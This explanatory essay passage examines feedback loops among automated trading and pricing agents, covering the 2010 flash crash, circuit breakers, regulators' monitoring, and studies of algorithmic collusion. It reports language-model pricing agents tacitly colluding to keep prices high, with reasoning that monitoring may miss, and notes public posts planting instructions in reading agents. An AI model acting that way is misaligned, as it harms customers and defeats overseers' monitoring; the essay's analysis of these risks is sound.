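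Financial regulators also have a clear reason to look for this kind of feedback. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up runs on bank deposits (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). He was also concerned about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Regulators seem unlikely to monitor smaller markets, such as used textbooks, in the same way.

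Outside observers can see only what is public, but they can choose where to look. Reid and colleagues report that two researchers who studied Moltbook counted 506 posts in 72 hours that tried to plant instructions in the agents reading them. Outsiders could count these attempts at contagion because the posts were public, but they could not have done the same for private negotiations or orders sent to a broker.

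Public incident databases mostly record harm that has already become public, and Reid and colleagues expect this to continue because companies want to protect their reputations. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that runaway loops are rare.

### Who has both the reason and the power

Stock exchanges have wide records, a reason to look and the power to act, since they can halt trading. The last premise, that no party has all three, is therefore false for them. Regulators can also reconstruct what happened from audit trails.

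Other venues have mixed incentives. If two sellers' tacit collusion keeps a price at $12 instead of $10, a marketplace that takes a 10% commission earns $1.20 per sale instead of $1, so it gains from the collusion as long as most buyers stay. A trading platform that charges per trade earns more when agents trade rapidly with one another. But a crash or an absurd price can drive customers away. A venue therefore has more reason to look for loops that would embarrass it than for loops that quietly raise its income.

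Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute give a more systematic account of who can act, sorting deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, so it can read all the logs and stop any agent without anyone else's permission. Loops can still form between its agents, but the organisation itself suffers much of the harm they cause.

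Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with common rules. The participants may agree these rules among themselves, or a mediator such as a marketplace may set them. Each organisation controls only its own agents, so it can have full visibility into them and still be unable to observe the wider pattern they are part of. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap.

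To close the gap, they suggest that the shared rules require participants to report incidents to one another, and that the shared infrastructure combine data from all of them into measures of the whole population. If those measures show a destabilising swing, circuit breakers could slow or pause activity. The main party able to act at this tier is therefore whoever runs the shared framework.

Their list of controls for destabilising swings includes nothing an individual operator can do. That seems too pessimistic for small loops, which one operator can stop by setting a price cap, but it is about right for 120 agents selling into a falling market.

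Competitors have pooled signals before. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. The banks had a common interest in doing this, because every bank loses money to fraud. But sellers who profit from high prices share no such interest with the people monitoring them, so Reid and colleagues would require operators to share monitoring data about collusion.

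In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Some operators may adopt common standards, but nobody can make the rest do so. No platform stands between the participants, so by default nobody can see the whole pattern and nobody maintains the monitoring. A single operator also can't halt a cascade that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues think it is unclear what legal protection someone who triggered such a wide halt would have for the disruption it caused. An operator can still limit how often its own agents act and how much they spend, and can refuse to deal with counterparties it doesn't trust.

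The pessimistic argument is therefore mostly right about open environments. It holds under federated governance if nobody builds the monitoring, and it is wrong under singular governance.

A company can build a system for human customers and find itself in an open environment a year later, without having changed anything, because those customers have started to bring their own agents. Reid and colleagues warn about such customers, which suggests an exception to their statement that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions.

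It is less clear how much the monitoring gap matters yet. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another by design and kept customer-facing agents to narrow tasks, but they were only a selection of firms in a fast-changing market. The gap may still be mostly a near-future problem for language-model agents, whereas pricing and trading programs from different companies have interacted for years. The proposed remedies are also only options so far, and nobody has yet shown that population-level monitoring of this kind would catch a loop in a real agent marketplace.

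### Data without understanding

Even a party with complete records might not understand them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents add a deeper problem to the familiar one of asymmetric information.

A used-car buyer faces asymmetric information. The seller knows about the faulty gearbox and the buyer doesn't, but both know what a gearbox is, so an inspection or a warranty can help. Under what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, an AI agent can predict people rather well, but people can't fully translate the learned picture of the world and the decision rule it acts on into their own concepts. More data doesn't solve this, because engineers can record a neural network's inputs, internal activity and outputs and still lack a reliable explanation of why it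 made a particular decision.

Market observers can normally infer what traders know from prices, because they have a fair idea of what traders want. That gets harder if the traders are agents with unknown objectives. Brunnermeier also expects that authorities couldn't verify collusion among such agents, and that the firms they regulate would change faster than the rules. He calls circuit breakers and kill switches partly an illusion.

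He presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's benefits in finance probably outweigh its risks. Saphir, who covered the symposium for Reuters, found the central bankers there more concerned with nearer-term matters.

The argument is a weaker objection to loop detection than it might seem, because a loop's gain depends on how much each agent's output changes when its input changes, and an observer can often estimate that from outside, as Eisen did. Suppose one opaque agent raises its price by 90 cents for every $1 increase in its rival's price, and the rival raises its own by $1.30 for every $1 increase in the first agent's. The gain is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, regardless of how either agent decides on its prices.

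Understanding each agent isn't enough either. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Rajan points to portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell, in the 1987 stock market crash. The strategy was easy to understand, but it was dangerous because many investors followed it at once.

Brunnermeier's objection has more force when an observer wants to do more than detect growth. A gain measured last week may not hold next week, because a learned rule can respond differently to prices it hasn't processed before. Collusion is even harder to identify. A steady price of $12 has no growth to measure, and to show that the sellers are keeping it high, an authority would need to know how their agents would react if one of them undercut the others. An experiment could show this, but an authority that only receives records can't run one.

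Rajan doubts that this makes AI qualitatively different from people, whose decisions are also hard to explain. Finance already deals with opaque traders through capital requirements, collateral, supervision and limits on size. A lender can demand more collateral without knowing why a trader bought something. Rajan also asks whether the contest is between humans and AI or between humans who all have AI to help them. Regulators could use AI to monitor AI, and Brunnermeier himself expects it to improve supervision.

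Rajan suggests that correlated behaviour may be the greater danger. To see how likely it is, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three different verses. This is very weak evidence, since agents that word a poem differently can still all decide to sell. He also cites Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, who found that differences in AI architecture and training weaken both coordination and predictability in coordination games. If that carries over to real markets, a mixed population of agents would be less likely to all rush into the same trade, but harder for an observer to forecast.

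The doubt about kill switches seems well founded for a different reason, which is that a market may depend on the agents. Switching off every agent that is selling may also switch off those that would have bought, and there may be nobody to take over. Brunnermeier gives the withdrawal of the AI model Mythos in June 2026 as an example of such dependence.

He proposes a separate market segment for human traders only. According to Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible*, he accepts that this segment might see little activity in normal times. In a crisis, regulators could halt the AI segment and let essential trading move to the human one. This would be expensive, but nobody would need to interpret the agents. His own proposal therefore assumes that people can stop a cascade they don't understand.

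A more practical disagreement is over whether venues should publish the level at which a circuit breaker trips. If agents know the threshold, they can rush to sell just before the market reaches it. Reid and colleagues, writing about agents that drain a shared resource, want the trigger kept secret for a similar reason. Brunnermeier expects AI agents to work out hidden rules and thinks only genuine randomness will prevent this. A venue could perhaps satisfy both by publishing a range and drawing each day's threshold from it at random, though it would then sometimes halt trading earlier than necessary.

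## Trading algorithms: the 2010 flash crash and the monitoring built since

Securities exchanges come closest to having the records, the incentive and the power to stop a runaway loop. Their best-studied test was the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated traders run by many firms helped drive US share prices down several percent in a few minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

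The standard account of the crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share markets.

### What happened on 6 May

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By mid-afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had lost about 300 points, or nearly 3%.

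At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Waddell & Reed owned shares and wanted to protect itself against a fall in their price. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The firm had sold a similar number of contracts earlier that year, partly by hand, and the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours. This time the program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

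The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold anything for long. These traders together held only about 3,300 contracts when they began to sell too, and they then competed with the fund for the remaining buyers. The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41.

The fall spread to New York through arbitrage, which is trading on price gaps between markets. Arbitrage firms bought the E-mini, which had become cheaper, and sold equivalent amounts of shares or of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY also fell about 3%.

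With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. Unfilled buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the CME's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

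Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' systems had stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, and some sell orders had no genuine buyers. They were matched instead with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers posted only because the rules required them to keep a quote in the market. Some shares changed hands at a penny and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow was down 998.5 points, or about 9%, at its lowest point, but most shares were back at sensible prices by 3:00 p.m.

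### Two loops

The effect of the fund's 9% rule depended on what other traders did with the contracts. Suppose each contract the program sells adds v contracts to trading volume in the next minute, counting the sale itself and every resale. The program then sells another 0.09v contracts in response, so the loop gain is 0.09v. If buyers keep what they buy, v is 1 and the gain is a harmless 0.09. If each contract changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45, and the program sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would in response to other people's trading alone. If each contract changes hands more than 11 times, the gain exceeds 1, and the program's own sales keep speeding it up.

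Nobody has a good figure for v on 6 May. But about 55,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds, and that volume alone allowed the program to sell roughly 5,000 more over the next minute, worth more than $250 million. Most of the trading in those 14 seconds was between firms that didn't want to keep the contracts.

This volume loop can't be the whole explanation, though, because the program sold more than twice as fast after the pause, while the price was recovering. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards.

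In the second loop, a fall in price made some traders sell and others withdraw their buy orders, so the next sale pushed the price down further. The gain of this loop is the amount of selling that a 1% fall triggers, multiplied by how far that selling moves the price. With only a hundredth of the morning's buy orders left, the same sale could move the price roughly a hundred times as far. A gain of 0.02 in the morning would then have risen to 2 by 2:45, even if no trader had changed its rule for when to sell.

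The five-second trading pause is a rough test for a feedback loop because it briefly froze the price that all the traders were reading. The news from Greece had not improved when trading resumed, yet buyers returned and the price rose. This suggests a loop, though bargain hunters may have been about to step in anyway, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause.

### Who noticed, and when

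| When | Who or what reacted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:45:28 p.m. | An automatic rule at the CME | E-mini trading paused for five seconds |
| Around the same time | Price checks inside trading firms | Many firms stopped trading |
| That evening | Regulators and exchanges | Regulators announced a review |
| 18 May 2010 | CFTC and SEC staff | They released preliminary findings |
| 30 September 2010 | CFTC and SEC staff | They released the full report |
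| April 2015 | US Department of Justice | It charged a trader with manipulation |

The CME's rule, called Stop Logic, used the exchange's full list of stop orders, which nobody else had. A stop order is an instruction, left with an exchange, to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each one is a small feedback rule, and a cluster of them can set off a cascade, because one sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic paused trading if the stop orders about to trigger would move the E-mini more than six index points, or roughly half a percent, regardless of why the price was falling or who had started the fall.

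The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too fast, but the same shares traded on a dozen or so other venues without that safeguard, and orders could go there instead. A market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

No one at a regulator stopped the crash. In a joint statement with the CFTC that day, the SEC (2010) promised to review "the unusual trading activity that took place briefly this afternoon". The full report came 147 days after the crash, partly because there was so much data. Some 250 firms had traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, and the records of share trades were spread across many venues.

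### The dispute over causes

One early explanation was a "fat-finger" error, a mistyped order to sell Procter & Gamble shares. Investigators ruled this out because the E-mini had fallen first. They also concluded that quote stuffing, in which a program floods an exchange with orders and cancels them almost at once, was not a major factor.

The CFTC and SEC staff gave most weight to the fund's sell order, which came in a volatile market with few buyers. Waddell & Reed denied that its trades had been disruptive, FOW reported. The denial had some merit, because the program worked as such programs normally do and never took more than its share of the volume. In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit" and described how arbitrage spread the shock from one market to others within minutes.

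Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors used CFTC records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade to study high-frequency traders. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these accounts traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. In a summary for the London School of Economics, they explain that intermediaries can bear only limited risk, so prices can swing wildly without important news once selling exceeds that capacity. They also found that high-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, which traditional market makers don't do. They concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by competing with everyone else to trade immediately.

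In its own review, the CME found no sign that high-frequency trading had played a role in the E-mini's fall, and concluded that automated trading had helped to stabilise the market. The CME earns fees from high-frequency traders, so its conclusions warrant some caution, but the finding that these traders' behaviour hardly changed partly supports them.

In 2015 the Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts. He had modified off-the-shelf software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Such orders make other traders think more people want to sell than really do. On 6 May 2010 his orders totalled about $200 million, and his program replaced or changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC said he was "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances"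 in the market that day. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

Sarao's guilt doesn't establish how much he contributed to the crash. According to prosecutors' own timeline, he switched the program off at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the E-mini's order book and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the regulators' original explanation fitted the data better. The journalist John Bates compared blaming Sarao to blaming lightning for starting a fire, which also needs something dry to burn.

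Neither suspect's conduct was enough by itself to cause the crash. Sarao had used similar tactics on many other days since 2009, and at least two sell programs as large as the fund's had gone through in the previous year, all without a crash. So it seems more useful to separate the trigger from the amplification. Investigators still disagree about the trigger, but most accounts agree that buyers had become scarce and that automated selling then fed on itself. The monitoring that followed mostly targets the amplification, which is sensible because a market will always have some large seller.

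Flash crashes also happened before 2010. Cheng Gao and Bruce Mizrach studied US shares from 1993 to 2011 and found breakdowns in market quality every year, with no unusual number in 2010.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

The SEC's main response for individual shares was a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down, which began in 2013. For large companies, the limits are usually 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade outside them. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, every US exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. This prevents orders from moving to other exchanges, as they did in 2010 when one exchange slowed down and others carried on. The bands also make trades at a penny practically impossible in a normal session.

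A slower feedback loop can avoid triggering the price bands because they move with the price. A share that loses 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without touching a 5% band.

US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Because falls are measured from the previous close, a slow fall counts in full. The index was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so today's rule would have halted trading. But these halts don't stop a runaway loop in one industry's shares, or one that pushes prices up.

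Futures exchanges have their own versions. The CME now has a rule called Velocity Logic, which keeps a price from moving too far, too fast. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) explains that Velocity Logic switches a contract into a "pre-open" state, in which traders can place orders but the exchange doesn't match them. Unlike Stop Logic, it reacts to any sharp move, whatever kind of order caused it.

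All of these are circuit breakers, and like the five-second pause, they work without anyone having to diagnose the cause. But because they react to prices, they can't distinguish a runaway loop from a justified fall.

### Kill switches inside firms

Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders at every venue. Firms must also cap the size and price of their orders, limit how often an algorithm may repeat a trade without human approval, and monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds. Before releasing an algorithm, they must test that it won't contribute to disorderly trading.

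Such controls are suited to faults within one firm, like the software error that ruined Knight Capital in 2012. They are much weaker against a loop between firms, because each firm checks only its own orders against its own limits. On 6 May the fund's program stayed well within any limit its owner would have set. Pre-release tests are also weak against loops between firms.

Kill switches can also make a crash worse. In 2010, many firms' systems stopped trading. This was reasonable for each firm, because cancelling its orders protected it, but it removed buyers that the rest of the market needed. A regulator would notice this effect only by looking at many firms together.

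### Surveillance and the audit trail

Exchanges also run surveillance teams that search trading records for misconduct, such as spoofing or trading on inside information. Most of this work involves looking for accounts that match a list of known abuses. It can be slow even when the teams have identified the right person. The CME had contacted Sarao about his orders by the time of the crash, and he went on trading for years. A feedback loop between law-abiding algorithms is even harder to find this way, because no account is breaking the rules.

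The flash crash also exposed the lack of a single record of US share trading, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which began collecting data in 2020. Brokers and exchanges report every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options, with precise times and a code for each customer. Investigators can use the trail to follow one customer across brokers and venues, which in 2010 took months of collecting and matching files.

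The Consolidated Audit Trail has two large gaps as a tool for detecting feedback loops. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, so the trail can help explain a crash but not stop one. It also leaves out futures, which the CFTC regulates, including the E-mini, where the 2010 crash began. Anyone tracing the same loop today would still have to join two sets of records.

Its political support has also weakened. Brokers have long complained about the cost, and critics object to a government-ordered database of everyone's trades. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring customers' names, addresses and years of birth. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how the industry should share the cost. Removing the names has little effect on finding loops as long as the customer codes remain, but a loss of funding would be a serious problem.

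Firms in Europe must record a code for the algorithm that made each trading decision. This would help regulators investigate loops, because they could distinguish two algorithms that belong to the same firm. But the codes don't show what an algorithm is built on, so if thirty firms' agents all relied on the same language model, their orders would carry thirty unrelated codes.

### Halts that misfired

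The new price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. When US markets opened, the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, most of them exchange-traded funds (ETFs).

An ETF holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because arbitrage firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. This negative feedback loop works only when the firms know both prices. That morning many of the underlying shares had not opened yet or were paused, so the firms couldn't tell what an ETF was worth and stopped trading it. The pauses were meant to stop runaway feedback, but they had interrupted a loop that kept prices stable. Some ETFs fell by more than a quarter while the shares they held lost far less. Some funds also reopened, hit their price bands and were paused again.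 The exchanges have since changed how they reopen paused shares.

China had a worse experience with market-wide halts. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The index triggered both halts on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day about half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

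The most likely explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the index reached a known threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. Once the index was down 5%, a further two-point fall would stop trading until the next day. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, which leaves more room for trading between halts. But Chinese shares were falling for other reasons that week, and the market fell again after the rule was removed, so the halts don't explain the whole decline.

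These cases make the CME's five-second pause look less like a general solution. It applied to one very liquid contract, ended before traders could worry about being unable to exit, and gave buyers time to check their data. A longer halt across many linked products removes information that traders use to correct one another's errors. Whoever sets the rule has to guess in advance whether the benefit of extra time will outweigh the loss of information.

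### What authorities expect from AI agents

All these controls date from when trading algorithms followed rules that someone had written or fitted to data for a narrow purpose. Central banks now want to know whether these controls will be enough for agents that plan and act more freely.

Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI risks. The Bank told the committee that it was running simulations focused on herding.

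In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) argued that authorities have to ask both whether firms use their models well and whether the system as a whole can "observe and contain their resulting behaviours". She is concerned that agents may respond alike to the same prompts or triggers and so amplify volatility when markets are under stress, particularly if their objectives have drifted from the original ones.

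Breeden wants central banks to use AI themselves to do the observing. One idea is a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation in which supervisors could study how participants react to one another. The Bank has already run stress exercises with several rounds, in which real firms learned what the others had done and then responded. These exercises come closer to measuring a feedback loop than any of the monitoring above, because they record how firms respond to each other's reactions. The Bank is also working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to test which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Their simulations include Project Logos, a market of language-model agents.

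To contain a meltdown caused by faulty AI models, she suggested exploring guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market. She also suggested exploring the idea of writing public policy goals into agents' objectives.

A market-wide switch could stop all trading or only AI agents. A switch that stops all trading is a circuit breaker with a new trigger, so the lessons of 2015 and 2016 apply directly. To stop only AI agents, the authority has to know which orders come from them, and possibly which model they use. Existing order records don't contain that information, so this kind of switch would need a registration system first.

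Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more worried about automated trading over time. In 2024 he argued that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, and that the trading manager remains responsible for what they do (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets depend on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The loss of buyers and sellers caused most of the damage in 2010.

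The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed two weeks later, on 26 November. It states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee looked at agents that respond to similar information and at agents that interact across different institutions. The first case corresponds to herding and the second to loops between operators, which official documents rarely list separately. In the United States, Michael Barr warned the same month about faster bank runs, a loop that no exchange could halt because depositors' agents would move money through banks and payment systems.

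### How close agentic trading is

One can reasonably argue that all this is premature. Breeden herself said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, only 2% of respondents used agents with broad autonomy. Language models are also too slow for high-frequency trading, where firms compete over millionths of a second. And managers who are accountable for an agent's losses have a strong motive to supervise it closely.

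The same survey found that 46% of respondents used agents that act within set limits. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms used agentic AI. Neither figure shows how many of these agents trade, and most probably summarise documents or handle customer queries. But the figures do suggest that many firms already have the technology and could extend it to trading fairly quickly.

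The 2% is also less reassuring than it looks, because Waddell & Reed's program did not have broad autonomy. It had one instruction and one limit, and kept to both. It was dangerous because of how other firms' programs reacted to it, so the 46% are at least as relevant to the risk of a runaway loop.

AI agents' slower speed is also a weaker protection than it seems. The steep part of the E-mini's fall lasted about four and a half minutes. An agent that took ten seconds over each decision could have acted 27 times in that time, enough to take part in a loop, although it would always be reacting to prices that faster traders had already moved. Agents could also form slower loops over hours or days, where price bands offer little protection.

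How soon this becomes a practical problem depends on how fast firms hand over decisions, and the authorities' expectations have shifted a good deal in a year. Breeden noted that the length of software task AI models can complete had gone from doubling every seven months to every four, and that the Bank had been surprised that spring. A survey of firms is a slow way to track such a change. It also counts a small broker and a large bank equally, although the feedback gain depends on the share of orders that agents place and how similarly they respond.

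## Pricing algorithms: loops that settle on high prices

Pricing agents can fall into a loop that keeps prices high and is harder to notice than a crash, because nothing looks unusual. Suppose two sellers' agents hold a price at $1.85 when competition would have pushed it down to $1.47. The sellers see steady sales and good profits, so they have no reason to investigate. Their customers see two similar prices, as they would in a competitive market, and nobody posts the $1.47 price for comparison.

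A loop that has settled on high prices is stable, so if one agent cuts its price by accident, both prices climb back. An alarm for accelerating prices would not go off. To detect the loop, an observer has to estimate what the competitive price would have been, or find out how each agent would react if the other undercut it.

### Agents that learn to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration. Its simulated sellers learned to set prices by trial and error. They could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price.

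The sellers used Q-learning, a simple method in which an agent keeps a table of how profitable each price has turned out to be in each situation. Here the situation, s, is the pair of prices from the previous round. After charging price p and earning profit π, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

The term in square brackets is the profit just earned plus the table's highest estimate of long-run profit from the new situation, s′. The factor δ makes later profits count slightly less, and α sets how much one round changes the old estimate. The agent usually picks the price with the highest entry, but early on it often tries others at random.

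In the simulated market, each seller's product costs $1 to make, and buyers choose between the two products or buy neither. With 100 potential buyers per round, the demand formula gives these profits:

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would, $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| A undercuts at $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | $41.17 | $20.08 |

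Undercutting earns A an extra $7.42 for one round. If B then drops to the competitive price for one round and A does the same, A earns $11.46 less in that round than if both had kept their prices high. So even one round of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, as long as A gives the next round's profit nearly as much weight as this round's.

The agents learned a version of this without being programmed to punish price cuts. When one trained agent cut its price, the other cut too, and prices stayed low for a while before both gradually returned to the high level. Profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, or about $30 to $33 a round in the example.

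The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At four price changes an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 14 years, and few sellers would wait that long for a pricing program to start working. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals. It also points out that the experiments commit competitors to the same algorithm. These are good reasons to doubt that shops would drift into collusion through Q-learning. A firm could train its agent in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its rivals' agents behave.

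### Language models don't need the training

A language model is already trained when a seller starts using it, so the objection about time doesn't apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent received its cost, up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a program.

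Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. An operator could write either sentence without much thought. When asked, the agents given the first version also answered correctly that lower prices sell more.

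The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their notes, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set prices again. Its prices were substantially higher.

Text that reads like fear of a price war helps keep prices up. But fewer than three in a thousand sentences in the logs mentioned a price war, so someone skimming could easily miss them. Even close reading may not be enough. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that monitoring an agent's stated reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion.

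The August 2026 version of the study by Fish and colleagues reports that the results hold with the newer GPT-5.2, with random noise in the market, and when the firms use different pricing agents. Other work suggests that the last finding may not extend to every mix of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), matched pairs of language-model agents colluded readily, but a language-model agent paired with a Q-learning agent did not. The language-model agent used its prices to signal cooperation, but the Q-learning agent could not interpret the signals, and prices kept falling.

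Both findings could be right, because two pricing agents can differ a little or a lot. If collusion depends on similar agents, model monoculture makes it more likely, and the paper's suggestion that policymakers encourage a variety of algorithms makes sense. Authorities would first need to know which algorithms firms use, and at present they generally don't.

These experiments are also much simpler than a real market. Each seller has one product, no new competitor enters, and no manager overrides the agent. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but adoption alone is not evidence of collusion. Testing for collusion requires prices from before and after sellers adopted the software.

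### German petrol stations

Germany has such prices for petrol. Its stations must report every price change to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, a public authority that passes the prices on to comparison apps. AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records to study its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

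No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the economists looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them explain the method in a summary for competition lawyers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they searched for the week of the sharpest break in four measures:

- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of response to competitors' changes
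- the response to shocks in the price of crude oil
- the response to local weather

They classed a station as an adopter if at least two measures showed structural breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

Adopters might have raised their margins anyway. A station with an ambitious new manager might buy software and also renegotiate its costs. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises software for hundreds of stations is unlikely to be reacting to one station's new manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

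The increase depended on local competition. Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without a local competitor, and in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov estimated that rise at almost 40% relative to markets where no station adopted. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should have helped a lone station too. In an early draft under the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) also found that margins started to rise only about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

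Where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the experiments, though a station that matches cuts may simply be competing for customers.

The main alternative explanation is that fast software raises prices without learning to collude. A station gains little from cutting its price if its rival matches the cut within minutes. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay in which faster pricing by only some sellers raises prices for all. The German results fit this explanation less well, because margins didn't change when only one of two stations adopted the software. But the study can't show how the software set prices or whether neighbouring stations used the same product. The economists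 know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any fuel brand or software firm.

The 2020 draft equated a 12% rise in margins with 1.5 cents a litre, so a 15% rise is just under 2 cents, or about €1 on a 50-litre tank. Drivers had little chance of noticing this, because ordinary movements in the oil price can easily hide it.

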